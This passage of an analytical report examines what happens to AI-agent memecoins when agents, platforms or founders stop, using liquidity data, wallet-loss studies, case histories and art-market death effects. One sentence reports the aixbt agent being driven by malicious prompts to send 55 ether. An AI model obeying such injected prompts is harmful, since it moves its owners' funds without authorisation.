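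Some tokens have far less available for trading. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, collected data on almost 35,000 memecoins in October 2024 and found 47 with reported market capitalisations above $1 billion. More than half of these had less than $1,000 available for trading, and nearly nine in ten had less than 0.1 per cent of their reported value available. People evidently created many of these valuations by making small purchases in nearly empty pools, so the figures are a poor guide to a coin with as many real traders as GOAT.

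*The Pairing Bias* (Li and Xu, 2026) provides better evidence for agent tokens. On Virtuals Protocol, people create AI agents and sell tokens linked to them, which buyers pay for with the platform's own token, VIRTUAL. Holders who want dollars must usually sell their agent tokens for VIRTUAL, then sell the VIRTUAL. On 1 October 2026, 273 tokens that traded this way had a combined market capitalisation of $271 million, but the markets that convert VIRTUAL into dollars could pay out only about $11.4 million.

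Li and Xu simulated selling part of the supply of every one of these tokens at once. Selling 1 per cent of the supply would have raised about half the listed value of the tokens sold, and selling 10 per cent would have raised about 16 per cent of their listed value. Better-chosen trades might have raised somewhat more, and the simulation cannot show whether new buyers would have arrived or existing ones left. If VIRTUAL holders had sold a tenth of their tokens at the same time, holders of the agent tokens would have received much less still, because both groups would have been competing for the same dollars. A shutdown of the whole platform could easily cause both groups to sell at once, but the shutdown of one small agent probably would not.

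Thieves face the same limit. In *No, Trump didn't make $50 billion from his memecoin*, White describes hackers who stole tokens with a reported value of $166 million but got only about $3 million for them, because their own sales crashed the price.

### Who gained and who lost

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined the trading records of 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 AI agent projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal and Zerebro. (This is Jay Yu, not the Yu who developed Zerebro.) By the end of February 2026, these wallets had together lost $191.7 million.

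Yu and colleagues calculated each wallet's profit or loss by comparing its balance from day to day. They treated every increase as a purchase at that day's median price and every decrease as a sale, and assumed that holders sold their oldest tokens first. They valued unsold tokens at the latest price. A wallet's total is its profit or loss on sales plus the paper profit or loss on its unsold tokens.

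| Project | Wallets | Median result | Average result | Share of wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$3.93 | −$14 | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | −$0.01 | +$84 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | +$38 | 23.7% |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$1.85 | −$874 | 26.7% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | −$16,614 | 6.2% |

The typical wallet lost very little. Even in the worst of the 11 projects, the median loss was about $30. Among the 259,016 wallets in profit, the top 1 per cent made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 per cent of all the gains. These 2,590 wallets were fewer than 3 in every 1,000 in the sample.

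The net loss of $191.7 million is far less than the losing wallets lost. If $1.81 billion was 81.4 per cent of the gains, total gains were about $2.2 billion, so the losing wallets must have lost about $2.4 billion. The net loss is much smaller because some holders gained mostly at the expense of others.

The net loss is also concentrated in one project. Aiccelerate DAO has 1 per cent of the wallets but accounts for almost seven-eighths of the total, or about $166 million, estimated by multiplying its average loss by its number of wallets. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million. Without Aiccelerate DAO, the net loss would be about $26 million, or less than $30 per wallet.

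Several features of the method make these numbers rough. Free tokens count as purchases, so someone who received a gift at the peak appears to have lost money they never spent. One person can use several wallets, and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens in one. The description of the method mentions no step for removing exchanges or liquidity pools. A pool gains tokens as the price falls, which would look like a series of badly timed purchases and might explain some of the largest losses.

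Valuing unsold tokens at the latest price, by contrast, makes holders' results look too good. GOAT holders as a group come out $24.1 million ahead by this measure. Because trading cannot create money, that gain must come from the estimated value of unsold tokens, losses by people outside the sample, or errors in the estimate.

Yu and colleagues also compared tokens' market capitalisations with the assets their agents managed. They report ratios above 10,000 for two agents, Axelrod and Vader AI, but their table supports this only for Axelrod. Axelrod's market capitalisation peaked at $22.7 million, and its treasury held at most $2,244. Vader AI's ratio was about 5,200. Established financial services on blockchains, such as the lending service Aave, have ratios below 1. If Axelrod had shut down at its peak and distributed its treasury, holders would have received about a hundredth of a cent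 for each dollar of market capitalisation.

Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. The teams behind two of the agent platforms in the study also gave interviews. These ties give little reason to doubt the figures, which are unflattering to the industry. They give more reason to be wary of the paper's conclusion that the losses are signs of an immature market, because that conclusion suits companies with a stake in the market.

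### Early buyers and failed launches

Data from launch sites show why so few wallets get the gains. In *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, Gafarov (2026) recorded 200,443 launches on Pump.fun over 88 hours in September 2026. Gafarov looked for groups of wallets that repeatedly acted together, for instance by buying the same new tokens within seconds of each other or drawing money from the same source.

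Gafarov found about 52,000 tokens with at least two known group members among the first minute's buyers. On average, the members together took out 0.21 SOL more per token than they put in, while people who bought after the first minute together took out 2.34 SOL less. The late buyers still had tokens, but these were worth little. Even if each late buyer could have sold everything without competition from the others, their combined shortfall would have been 2.16 SOL. Most of their money went to other early buyers, the tokens' creators and fees, so the coordinated groups were only a small part of the reason that late buyers did badly.

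Gafarov simulated an outsider who bought tokens after a group's activity became visible, with various delays, costs and selection rules. This trader lost money in all 32 versions and did no better than one who picked tokens at random.

Very few tokens get far enough to produce large losses. Marino and colleagues found that 4,338 of the 655,770 tokens launched on Pump.fun in September 2025 graduated, or about 1 in 150. Gafarov's figure a year later was 2.8 per cent, but it leaves out launches with incomplete records, most of which never had a recorded buyer. Graduation is also a low bar, since half of the tokens that graduated in 2025 did so within about four and a half minutes. In Gafarov's data, 53 per cent of launches never had more than one SOL in their curve. If the agent behind one of these tokens stopped, its holders could together lose access to a couple of hundred dollars at most,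 at the 2025 exchange rate.

### Transfers, paper gains and real losses

If a holder pays $2,000 for an agent's tokens, sees their listed value climb to $50,000, and sells them for $300 after the agent stops posting, the holder has lost $1,700 of the money they paid. The holder may well say that the shutdown cost $49,700, but the other $48,000 was a gain that existed only on paper.

The $1,700 is a transfer. It went into the pool when the holder bought the tokens, and people who sold later took it out. The holder lost the money, but the sellers have it, so society as a whole is no poorer. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models trading between manipulators and the people who copy them as nearly zero-sum for the same reason. If the sellers had already gone before the shutdown, the transfer was complete by then, and the shutdown removed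 the holder's chance of recovering the money from someone else.

A shutdown can also cause a new transfer of money among the people who still hold tokens when it happens. In the pool example, holders could take out at most $990,000 in total, before or after the news, but the news changed who got it. Those who sold first received up to ten cents a token, while those who heard a day later received a fraction of a cent. Anyone who knew about the shutdown in advance could have gained at the other holders' expense.

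The $48,000 is harder to classify. A single small holder could have sold near the listed price on any day before the shutdown, so for that person the gain was almost as good as money. But treating the fall in market capitalisation as the damage is a mistake, because it adds up what each holder could have received by selling alone, which is more than buyers would ever have paid all of them together.

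Even for one trader, a paper gain is often hard to turn into cash. In *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins* (2026), Gafarov modelled accounts that started with one SOL and followed the most successful token-creating teams, chosen with hindsight. The main account ended with more than one SOL on paper in all eight periods that had a suitable team, but its free cash exceeded one SOL in only five. Unsold tokens made up 17 to 94 per cent of its value.

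When an agent stops, holders as a group also lose the money that future buyers would have paid them. Suppose newcomers would have spent another $2 million on the token over the following year. Current holders lose the chance to sell to them, but the newcomers keep their $2 million, and many of them would later have lost money themselves. An operator who keeps the agent running to protect current holders is therefore partly protecting them with newcomers' money, unless buying the token gives the newcomers something they value and couldn't get otherwise, such as entertainment.

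The real losses, after transfers between holders cancel out, include missed rent, anxiety, damaged relationships, and the time and fees that went into trading. Transfers also do harm when they move money from people who need it to people who don't. Losing $1,700 may be a disaster for someone with no other savings, but it would matter little to the owner of the wallet that made $158.2 million on ai16z. Blockchain records don't show holders' incomes or states of mind, so they can't establish how common such disasters are. The small median losses suggest that serious hardship affects a minority of holders, but with more than half a million losing wallets, that minority is probably large enough to matter.

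A shutdown clearly causes some of this distress, particularly if it comes without warning. But people who put their savings into a token had already spent that money, and much of the fall in price often happens before the shutdown. If Truth Terminal had stopped in late October 2026, holders could have lost at most GOAT's remaining value of about $14 million, and they could have sold their tokens for only part of that.

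A shutdown may not fully explain even a sudden crash that follows it, since tokens can crash without one. Redmond reports in *Crypto token plunges 70%, taking market cap below $1 billion* that the price of MemeCore's token fell by 75 per cent in five minutes for no obvious reason. The fairest estimate of losses from a shutdown would compare what holders received with what they would have received if the agent had continued. The stopping-risk model implies that holders of a token already losing a fifth of its value each month would have lost most of their money within a year anyway.

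### Borrowing and planning against paper wealth

One objection is that people act on paper wealth as if it were money. Someone whose wallet app shows $50,000 may take on a bigger mortgage, leave a job or stop saving for retirement. When that figure collapses, a holder who borrowed more still owes the debt, even if the tokens were never worth $50,000.

Loans secured on tokens strengthen the objection. Li and Xu note that lending services on blockchains value a customer's tokens at the listed price. In the pool example, 10 million tokens have a listed value of $1 million, and a cautious-looking lender might lend half of that, $500,000. If other holders sell 90 million tokens before the lender sells these 10 million, the lender will get about $9,100 for them and lose more than $490,000. Ten such loans would put $5 million at risk, five times as much as the pool ever held. The money in the pool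 therefore limits what holders can get by selling, but not the losses that a fall in price can cause.

An account of a shutdown should include these losses, but measure them by the size of the debts and commitments rather than by the market capitalisation. If holders of a $100 million token have borrowed $5 million against it, the borrowing puts $5 million at risk. Part of that is a transfer from lenders to borrowers. Someone who borrowed $500,000 and owes nothing beyond the tokens keeps the money, and has in effect sold the tokens to the lender for more than they are now worth. A borrower who is personally liable has to repay money they may no longer have.

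The objection also applies to any fall in the price, whatever the cause. A loan against GOAT at its peak would have gone bad in 2025 even though Truth Terminal was still posting. Li and Xu recommend that lenders value tokens by what a large sale would bring in. A lender who did this in the pool example, and assumed that other holders would also be selling, would have lent almost nothing against the 10 million tokens, so much of the debt would not have existed when the agent stopped.

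## What happened to agent tokens when the output or the backing stopped

A token's liquidity pool limits what holders can recover after a shutdown, but it doesn't predict how far the price will fall. Several tokens fell by between 9 and 98 per cent after losing a bot's posts, access to a platform or a founder's public support. Some of the largest falls happened while the software was still running.

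### Bots that lost their voice

The closest thing to a test of what happens to a token when its agent stops posting came more than a year before Truth Terminal. Explain This Bob was a Twitter bot that Prabhu Biswal, from India, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. When people tagged it under a tweet, it replied with a joking summary. It had more than 400,000 followers, and BOB, a memecoin that drew on the bot's fame, had existed since April 2023. On 18 June 2023 Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, called the account a scam, and Twitter suspended it shortly afterwards. According to CryptoPolitan's *Popular Twitter AI Bot Suspension Causes BOB Slide By 45% on Sunday* (2023), BOB fell that day from $0.000031 to $0.000016. This 48 per cent fall left the coin with a market capitalisation of about $13 million.

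Musk's accusation probably caused part of the fall. His tweet "I love bob" had helped to push the price up in April, so the coin lost a famous supporter on the same day as its bot. But the price probably fell less than it would have if the bot had been gone for good, because holders hoped it would return and campaigned for it under the slogan #FREEBOB. Suppose traders saw a 40 per cent chance that the bot would come back and restore the old price, and expected the coin to keep only a fifth of its value otherwise. They would then have paid 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of the old price, which is almost exactly what they did pay. These numbers are invented, but a coin can keep half its value after a suspension and still depend heavily on its bot.

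GOAT had a similar fall in autumn 2024 without any interruption. After Truth Terminal made a typing error, some traders began to doubt that a language model was writing its posts. BeInCrypto reported that GOAT halved in a day, from $0.40 to $0.20, then recovered to $0.33 after Ayrey explained that models that imitate text also produce its mistakes. The episode supports the idea that buyers were paying partly for the authorship. It also shows that a coin of this kind can lose half its price in a day over something as minor as a typing error, which makes BOB's fall weaker evidence.

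A technical failure would be a cleaner test of what happens to a token when its agent stops posting, because it involves no accusation and gives no sign of the founder's plans. Well-documented cases are hard to find, and the nearest is aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025 someone got into its dashboard and used malicious prompts to make it send 55 ether, worth about $100,000. The team then paused the data dashboard and moved the agent's keys, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). Any fall in the token's price that day would have reflected the theft and doubts about security at least as much as the pause.

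### Suspensions and bans on X

Some agents can move elsewhere when a platform shuts them out. Bankr is an agent that trades crypto for people who send it short text commands. X and the messaging service Telegram both suspended it on 9 October 2025, only hours after it had launched on Telegram. The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025) describes how Bankr's founder directed users to its website terminal and to smaller networks such as Farcaster. X restored the account within hours. Bankr's output therefore never stopped completely, and the interruption was too short to show much about the value of its posts.

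On 15 January 2026 X went further and banned all apps that reward people for posting. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed them for a flood of AI-written spam and said the site would improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore", as quoted in The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). One of the companies affected, Kaito, gave users tokens and other perks for posting about crypto projects. Its token, KAITO, fell 20 per cent within minutes, from $0.70 to $0.56. Squiffs, in *KAITO Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards*, put the day's loss at 17 per cent. The OECD incident record *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* states that Kaito and its rival Cookie DAO immediately closed the affected products.

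*X Policy Shift Triggers InfoFi Collapse as Social Token Prices Slide* (Le, 2026) reports that the rival's token, COOKIE, fell by about 15 per cent and the whole sector by more than 10 per cent. We can't tell from these figures how KAITO would have performed without the ban, because the ban hit the other companies too. But the figures suggest that losing one platform is much less damaging to a company that can change its product than to a coin backed only by a bot.

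Tokens without an AI persona provide a baseline. *Recent Account Suspension Causes Decline in Monad's MON Coin* (Miller, 2026) reports that MON, the token of an ordinary blockchain project, fell by nearly 9 per cent in a day when X suspended the project's account without explanation in April 2026. *Solana Memecoins TRUMP, FARTCOIN Tank After Pump.fun's X Ban* (Gola, 2025) reports that those two memecoins also fell by up to 9 per cent in June 2025, after X suspended the launch site Pump.fun and its co-founder. Bad publicity and worry about access may therefore lower a token's price by around a tenth, whether or not it has an agent, whereas BOB lost about five times as much.

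### Founders who stepped back

The largest sudden price falls followed announcements by people. In January 2026 traders on Bags, a Solana launch site, were buying tokens named after open-source AI projects. Someone would create a token around a developer's work and assign the developer a share of the trading fees, hoping the developer would publicly endorse it. One of these tokens, GAS, was named after Gas Town, software engineer Steve Yegge's program for coordinating teams of AI coding agents. Gas Town has no persona and publishes no story, so the token's story was largely about Yegge and what he might build.

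GAS went on sale on 13 January, and Yegge wrote about it approvingly less than two days later. The token's value peaked at about $60 million on 15 or 16 January. On 17 January Yegge posted that he would spend less time with the crypto community to work on Gas Town. The token lost more than half its value within 24 hours, according to SolanaFloor's *Solana AI Meta Collapses as Developers Distance Themselves From Memecoins*. He soon wrote in a longer post that he had not created GAS and did not control it, and that it gave holders no ownership of his work. The Defiant's *GAS Tanks 90% After AI Dev 'Steps Back'* put the token's value at $1.1 million, 98 per cent below the peak. Yegge had received about $300,000 in fees.

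The token RALPH is a good comparison for GAS because it traded on the same site at the same time and probably attracted many of the same buyers. It was named after a technique for running coding agents in a loop, and Geoffrey Huntley, who developed the technique, had endorsed it. While Yegge was withdrawing, RALPH fell 76 per cent, from nearly $50 million to $12 million, although Huntley had not withdrawn. RALPH then recovered to a new high of $58.7 million on 21 January, but GAS did not recover. This is the best evidence from any of these cases that a founder's support in itself added to a token's value.

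RALPH's recovery was brief. *RALPH and GAS Suffer Sharp Losses* (Bashir, 2026) reports that blockchain analysts noticed Huntley's wallet had sold 7.68 million RALPH for about $245,000, and that the token lost 96 per cent in a day, ending at a market value of $1.5 million. Huntley had sold less than 1 per cent of the supply and said he still owned some. The sale must have lowered the price somewhat, but most of the fall came afterwards, since he received about 3 cents a token and the price later stood at 0.16 cents. Holders seem to have taken the sale as a sign that he might leave. Another possible explanation, which Bashir mentions, is that the people who launched these tokens had manipulated the supply and coordinated their profit-taking. GAS fell a further 48 per cent over the same 24 hours, while political tension was also pushing down riskier investments.

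A token can also lose value when buyers learn that it never had the backing they assumed. Clawdbot, later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw, is an open-source AI assistant by the developer Peter Steinberger. Someone created a memecoin called CLAWD, which climbed to $16 million. When Steinberger said publicly that he had never issued a token and never would, it fell 95 per cent to $800,000, according to FastBull. *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand* (Okoth, 2026) dates the dispute to 27 January 2026 and describes how scammers seized the project's old accounts during its change of name and used them to promote tokens, falsely claiming a connection with Steinberger. Clawdbot itself kept working throughout.

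MOLT, a memecoin about a website where AI bots talk to each other, fell 75 per cent from a peak of $93 million around the same time, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*. Nobody had closed the website, or disowned the coin as Steinberger had disowned CLAWD. A coin that has just risen very fast may lose three-quarters of its value anyway, so Steinberger's announcement may explain only part of CLAWD's fall.

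### From ai16z to ElizaOS

The token ai16z was worth far more than any of these, and its decline took nineteen months. It launched on Solana on 24 October 2024, two weeks after GOAT, as an investment fund that an AI would supposedly manage. Holders could propose investments and vote on them alongside an agent called Marc AIndreessen, a parody of the investor who had sent Truth Terminal $50,000. The fund's developers, led by Shaw Walters, also published Eliza, free software for building agents.

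*ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026) puts the token's peak at $2.6 billion on 2 January 2025, while other accounts give $2.4 billion or $2.5 billion. The first crash came within days, and by mid-January the token had lost 52 per cent in a week, according to Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025), although nobody had switched anything off. Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, objected to the project's name, and on 26 January Walters announced that the project would become ElizaOS, a platform for building agents instead of a fund.

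In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of both Walters and his company, Eliza Labs. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions and account suspension* (2025) reports that the company sued X that August, saying X had pressed it to buy a licence for $50,000 a month and then suspended its account without warning. The suspension kept the token's main promoters from posting on the site where most of its buyers probably were. Its immediate effect on the price is unclear. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025), a daily summary of the project's software work and online discussions, recorded a 30 per cent fall in one day in late July, along with complaints about the suspension. Traders had known about the suspension for a month by then, so it probably did not cause that fall by itself.

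In November 2025 the project replaced the old token with a new one, ELIZAOS. Holders received six new tokens for each old one, but the total supply rose tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion, so each holder's share of the total shrank by two-fifths. If every old token had been exchanged, holders would have received 6.6 billion new ones, or 60 per cent of the supply. Holders later alleged that the other 40 per cent had gone to the team's wallets.

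X restored the accounts at the end of December, after six months. Within a day ELIZAOS rose by more than 150 per cent, to $0.0064, and its market capitalisation reached $48 million, according to MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025). If the return of the accounts caused the whole rise, their absence had been keeping the price about 60 per cent lower than it would have been. But on the same day Walters gave a live talk on X about a new project called Jeju, as ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for 30 December noted, and he promised followers that they would like what the team had built. Some buyers may have been reacting to the new project or to the rising price itself.

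The rise recovered little of early investors' losses. Someone who bought $1,000 of tokens at the January 2025 peak and later exchanged them for the new token would have had about $99 at its November high, about $6.50 just before X restored the accounts and about $16 the day after.

By the end of March 2026, holders were discussing a fall of 99.5 per cent. ElizaOS (2026) summarises their explanations. They accused the team of selling tokens, objected to the exchange of old tokens for new, and complained that Walters was absent and had contradicted himself about memecoins going to zero. They also pointed out that the project paid its developers in ELIZAOS. As the price fell, each salary required more tokens, and developers who sold them pushed the price down further. This is a version of the treasury problem in the stopping-risk model.

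These are the views of disappointed holders, and the records don't show which of them were right. According to the same summary, programmers were still working on the Eliza software, but holders felt the project had been abandoned because nobody was giving them a reason to think that work made the token valuable.

In April 2026 Walters announced the closure of Eliza Labs. ElizaOS (2026) reported that the treasury was running out and the company had missed its revenue targets. The crypto exchange Bitget had already delisted the token because too few people were trading it. Later that month a law firm sued Eliza Labs on behalf of token holders, and the settlement used up what remained of the treasury.

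On 4 August 2026 Walters wrote that the token was "dead. Completely", and that its foundation was winding down and would not buy tokens to support the price. He also said he would never let another token near Eliza, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The price fell about 19 per cent. Le's *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement* (2026) put the market capitalisation afterwards at $2.15 million, which left the $1,000 investment worth less than $1. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* gives $305,000, apparently for the old ai16z token, which still had its own price.

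If the $2.15 million figure came after the whole 19 per cent fall, the statement removed about $500,000 of market capitalisation, or about one five-thousandth of the peak value. Exchanges kept trading the token, and Walters was already raising money to develop the software without it.

### Decline with nothing switched off

Most agent tokens lost their value without any comparable announcement. Blockworks found that the sector fell 43.5 per cent, to $11.3 billion, in about a week from its peak on 6 January 2025. Virtuals Protocol's token, VIRTUAL, fell 46 per cent in a week, and aixbt's token fell 28 per cent. Later that year, DL News' *AI agent tokens drop 50% in weeks* reported that most agent tokens had fallen to zero. It put the sector's peak at $10 billion, about half the $20 billion implied by Blockworks' figures, so any total depends heavily on which tokens it includes.

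Other small cryptocurrencies fell too, with an index of 50 of them losing nearly 70 per cent between the start of 2025 and early December, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Reels From a $200 Billion Crash as Casino Crowd Moves On* (2025). The wider market therefore explains much of ai16z's decline, but not why it lost almost all its value.

The most thorough count is in the latest figures from *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which cover 275 tokens linked to AI agents that had a market value on 6 April 2025. On 1 September 2026, 195 of them, or 71 per cent, were still trading. The total market capitalisation had fallen by 36.4 per cent, from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion.

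The 80 tokens that stopped trading accounted for $236 million, or less than 4 per cent, of the loss. The rest came from tokens that still traded. In a narrower group that Shen and colleagues followed, the 59 surviving projects kept 76 per cent of their combined value, but the median project kept only 21.8 per cent. Two large projects, NEAR Protocol and Venice.ai, made up 70 per cent of the remaining value.

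These figures also give a rough estimate of the stopping risk. If 71 per cent of tokens survive seventeen months, about 2 per cent stop trading each month. In the stopping-risk model, holders who want a return of 1 per cent a month, and expect to keep a tenth of their money if trading ends, would need the price to grow by about 2.9 per cent a month while trading continues. The median surviving project lost about 8.6 per cent a month. For a typical holder, the gradual fall in price was a much bigger problem than the risk that trading would end.

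However, the end of trading does not reliably show that an agent has stopped posting. ELIZAOS still trades although its founder has declared it dead, and an exchange may drop a token whose agent is still posting. The sample also represents coins like GOAT poorly, because it begins after the crash of early 2025, leaves out tokens listed only as AI memecoins, and draws most of its value from blockchains and computing networks that do not depend on a persona. The surviving projects that create content are probably the closest to a posting agent. The median project in that group kept 20 per cent of its value, but the group was small.

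Shen and colleagues also examined whether anyone was still working on these projects. Among the tokens on the market in September 2026, they found 364 whose projects had public code. They counted a token as alive if its market capitalisation was above $1 million, and the code as alive if someone had updated it within the past 180 days.

| | Token above $1 million | Token below $1 million |
|---|---|---|
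| Code updated within 180 days | 120 | 107 |
| No recent update | 50 | 87 |

Of the projects with recent code updates, 53 per cent had a live token, compared with 36 per cent of those without. The link is fairly weak: 107 teams were working on projects whose tokens had almost no value, and 50 tokens had kept a substantial price although work on the code had apparently stopped. It may also run in either direction, because a valuable token helps to pay programmers. Updating code is also not the same as posting.

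Across the whole market, two-thirds of the tokens were worth less than $1 million, and 39 per cent less than $100,000. Shen and colleagues conclude that the typical agent token is dormant rather than a young project waiting for investors. Webull's *An AI Agent Token Once Worth $2.4 Billion* concluded in August 2026 that practically all of the earliest agent tokens were close to worthless.

### How much of the loss stopping explains

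| Token | What ended | Fall | Similar tokens at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOB | The bot's Twitter account, June 2023 | 48% in a day | No figure |
| KAITO | Permission to pay for posts on X, January 2026 | 20% in minutes | COOKIE down 15%, after the same ban |
| GAS | The founder's promotion, January 2026 | 98% from its peak | RALPH down 76% |
| RALPH | Confidence in the developer after he sold, January 2026 | 96% in a day | GAS down 48% |
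| CLAWD | The belief that the developer was involved, January 2026 | 95% from its peak | MOLT down 75% |
| MON (no agent) | The project's X account, April 2026 | 9% in a day | No figure |
| ELIZAOS | The last of the founder's support, August 2026 | 19% | No figure |

Comparing GAS with RALPH gives the best chance of separating the effect of a founder's withdrawal from a general fall in prices. If GAS had fallen by 76 per cent, as RALPH did over roughly the same days, it would have been worth about $14.4 million instead of $1.1 million, so Yegge's withdrawal would account for $13.3 million of the $58.9 million loss, or a little under a quarter. But his posts probably frightened RALPH's holders too, since SolanaFloor describes them as the start of the wider collapse. RALPH had recovered by 21 January, and if GAS could have done the same with Yegge's continued support, his withdrawal accounts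 for nearly all of the loss. The evidence doesn't narrow this range.

For tokens that lasted longer, the agent's stopping explains much less of the total loss. If a token loses 90 per cent of its value while its agent is posting, then half of the remainder when the agent stops, the shutdown accounts for only 5 of the 95 percentage points lost. Yet the shutdown halves the value of what the remaining holders still have, so anyone who bought the day before loses half their money. ELIZAOS is an extreme example. It had so little value left by August 2026 that no announcement could have added much to its total loss.

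These estimates are weak partly because the cases are few and unlikely to be typical. Reporters write about an interruption when the token's price collapses, so cases where a bot goes quiet and the price hardly moves go unreported. GAS, RALPH and CLAWD also crashed within about ten days of each other, so they are closer to one episode than to three independent tests. None of the three had an agent that talked to the public as Truth Terminal does, so BOB is the only case in the table where an agent itself stopped talking to the public.

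Another problem is that holders often sell in anticipation of the event. GAS had already lost more than half its value when Yegge published his formal statement, and a critical account that mkalus reposted also puts the start of the selling before the statement. ElizaOS holders had watched the treasury shrink for months before Walters gave up on the token.

A small fall on the day may therefore hide a large effect. Suppose ELIZAOS would be worth 90 per cent less without support from Walters and the foundation than with that support guaranteed. If holders already thought it 97 per cent likely that the support would end, they would have paid only about 13 per cent of the guaranteed value. Confirmation that it had ended would have brought the price down to 10 per cent, a fall of about a fifth. The price fell by roughly that much in August 2026, but it would have fallen just as far if holders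 had expected the support to continue and the support had accounted for only about a fifth of the price.

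## How markets react when a founder, influencer or artist dies

Twitter could have restored Explain This Bob, and Yegge could have returned to promoting GAS. Holders knew this, so the prices of BOB and GAS after the news still reflected some hope of a return. Death is permanent, so human deaths are better evidence of what happens when a source of stories ends for good.

Economic theory predicts that a painter's death will raise the price of their finished paintings, which survive the painter and will face no competition from new ones. A founder's death should lower the share price of a company that relies on the founder's new ideas, because a share is a claim on future output.

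### Paintings

The first study of the "death effect" in art prices, by Ekelund, Ressler and Watson in 2000, used 630 auction sales of work by 21 Latin American artists. It found that prices peaked in the years just after an artist's death. The economist Ronald Coase provided the explanation. A painter is the only supplier of their own work but cannot charge a monopolist's price, because buyers know the painter can always make more and have no reason to believe a promise to stop. Once the painter dies, buyers know the supply won't grow, so they will pay more.

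Ursprung and Wiermann (2008), in *Reputation, Price, and Death*, added a second effect that works against the first. Collectors who buy a young artist's work are often betting that the artist will become famous, and an early death can ruin the bet. In their numerical example, an artist starts work at 20 and produces the same amount every year. Each year's output lowers the value of every piece by 0.1 because the work is less scarce. Until the artist is 70, it also adds 0.2 because the artist is better known. Starting from a value of 10, the price after a death at 40 is

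10 + 20 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 12

A 40-year-old artist will most probably live long enough for the final price to be above 13, so collectors pay more than 12 while the artist is alive and lose money if the artist dies at 40. For a 70-year-old artist, the price is 15 if they die at once but only 14 if they work until 80. Buyers who expect more paintings therefore pay less than 15 while the artist is alive, and death raises the price.

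Ursprung and Wiermann used 436,308 auction sales between 1980 and 2005 to test whether the price of an artist's work changed in the year of death and the two years after, allowing for size, medium, auction house and the state of the art market. Prices fell when artists died young. The effect was zero for deaths at some age between 63 and 75, depending on the statistical model, and peaked at a rise of 11 to 14 per cent for deaths between 83 and 88.

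*When a Master Dies* (Pénasse, Renneboog and Scheinkman, 2020) seems to contradict the finding about young artists. The study matched 246 artists who died at 65 or younger with artists of similar age, sales, prices and reputation who lived for at least ten more years. Early death raised prices by 54.7 per cent and the number of auction sales by 63.2 per cent, and both effects lasted at least ten years. An earlier version of the paper put the rises at 80 and 84 per cent when the death was also sudden.

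Reputation probably explains most of the disagreement. Pénasse and colleagues found no effect for artists who had not yet established a reputation, and they could measure prices only for the 76 artists whose work was already selling at auction before they died. Ursprung and Wiermann's much larger sample includes thousands of obscure artists. Ursprung and Zigova (2020), in *Diff-in-Diff in Death*, give the same explanation for their results for 106 well-known artists. Their estimates for individual artists range from a 50 per cent fall to a 110 per cent rise. About half the estimates were too small to distinguish from zero, so a rise is far from certain even for famous artists.

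*Posthumous Trading Patterns Affecting Artwork Prices* cites evidence that the death effect disappears once researchers control for the artist's life expectancy at the time of each sale. The scarcity explanation can still hold, because this finding suggests that prices depend on how much more work buyers expect the artist to produce, which falls to zero at death.

The artist Keith Haring's death is a useful test because the art market expected it. Haring announced in 1988 that he had AIDS, which had no effective treatment then, and he died in 1990 at the age of 31. Ursprung and Zigova found that prices for his work jumped after the announcement and not after his death. Their estimates of the jump range from about 75 to 130 per cent. He is only one artist, but the timing is consistent with buyers reacting to the news that output will end. By the same logic, if an operator plans to shut down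 an agent, most of the price change should come when the operator announces it.

### Recorded music

A record company can sell as many copies of an album as people want, so a singer's death does not make the albums scarce. Any rise in sales after the death must come mainly from the attention it draws.

*Music, Death, and Profits* (Renard and Gretz, 2019) analysed daily sales of 3,101 albums connected with 81 musicians who died between early 2015 and late 2017. Its model implies that an album's sales on the day of the death were about 4.3 times their normal level. The paper reports this as a rise of 145.3 per cent, but that figure is a coefficient from a model of the logarithm of sales and must be converted to give the actual change.

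| Days after the death | Album sales compared with when the artist was alive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 7.2 times |
| 10 | 3.1 times |
| 100 | 48% higher |
| 500 | 15% higher |

Renard and Gretz conclude that after a musician dies, album sales mostly stay above their previous level for years. The evidence is strong for the first year but patchier after that, because the later estimates include only musicians who died early in the study period, and many of the daily figures are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The study also excludes days when an album sold no copies.

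Renard and Gretz also describe earlier work by Brandes, Nüesch and Franck, who compared sales of 446 albums in the seven weeks before and after the artist's death. Sales rose by 54.1 per cent on average, and by more for an artist's better albums. Brandes and colleagues interpret the news coverage as a kind of advertisement from which new customers learn what to buy.

An agent that stopped posting might well attract a burst of attention too. People would read its old posts and share the best ones. But the posts are free, so token holders would benefit only if some readers bought the token. Most of the interest would probably fade within months.

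### Chief executives

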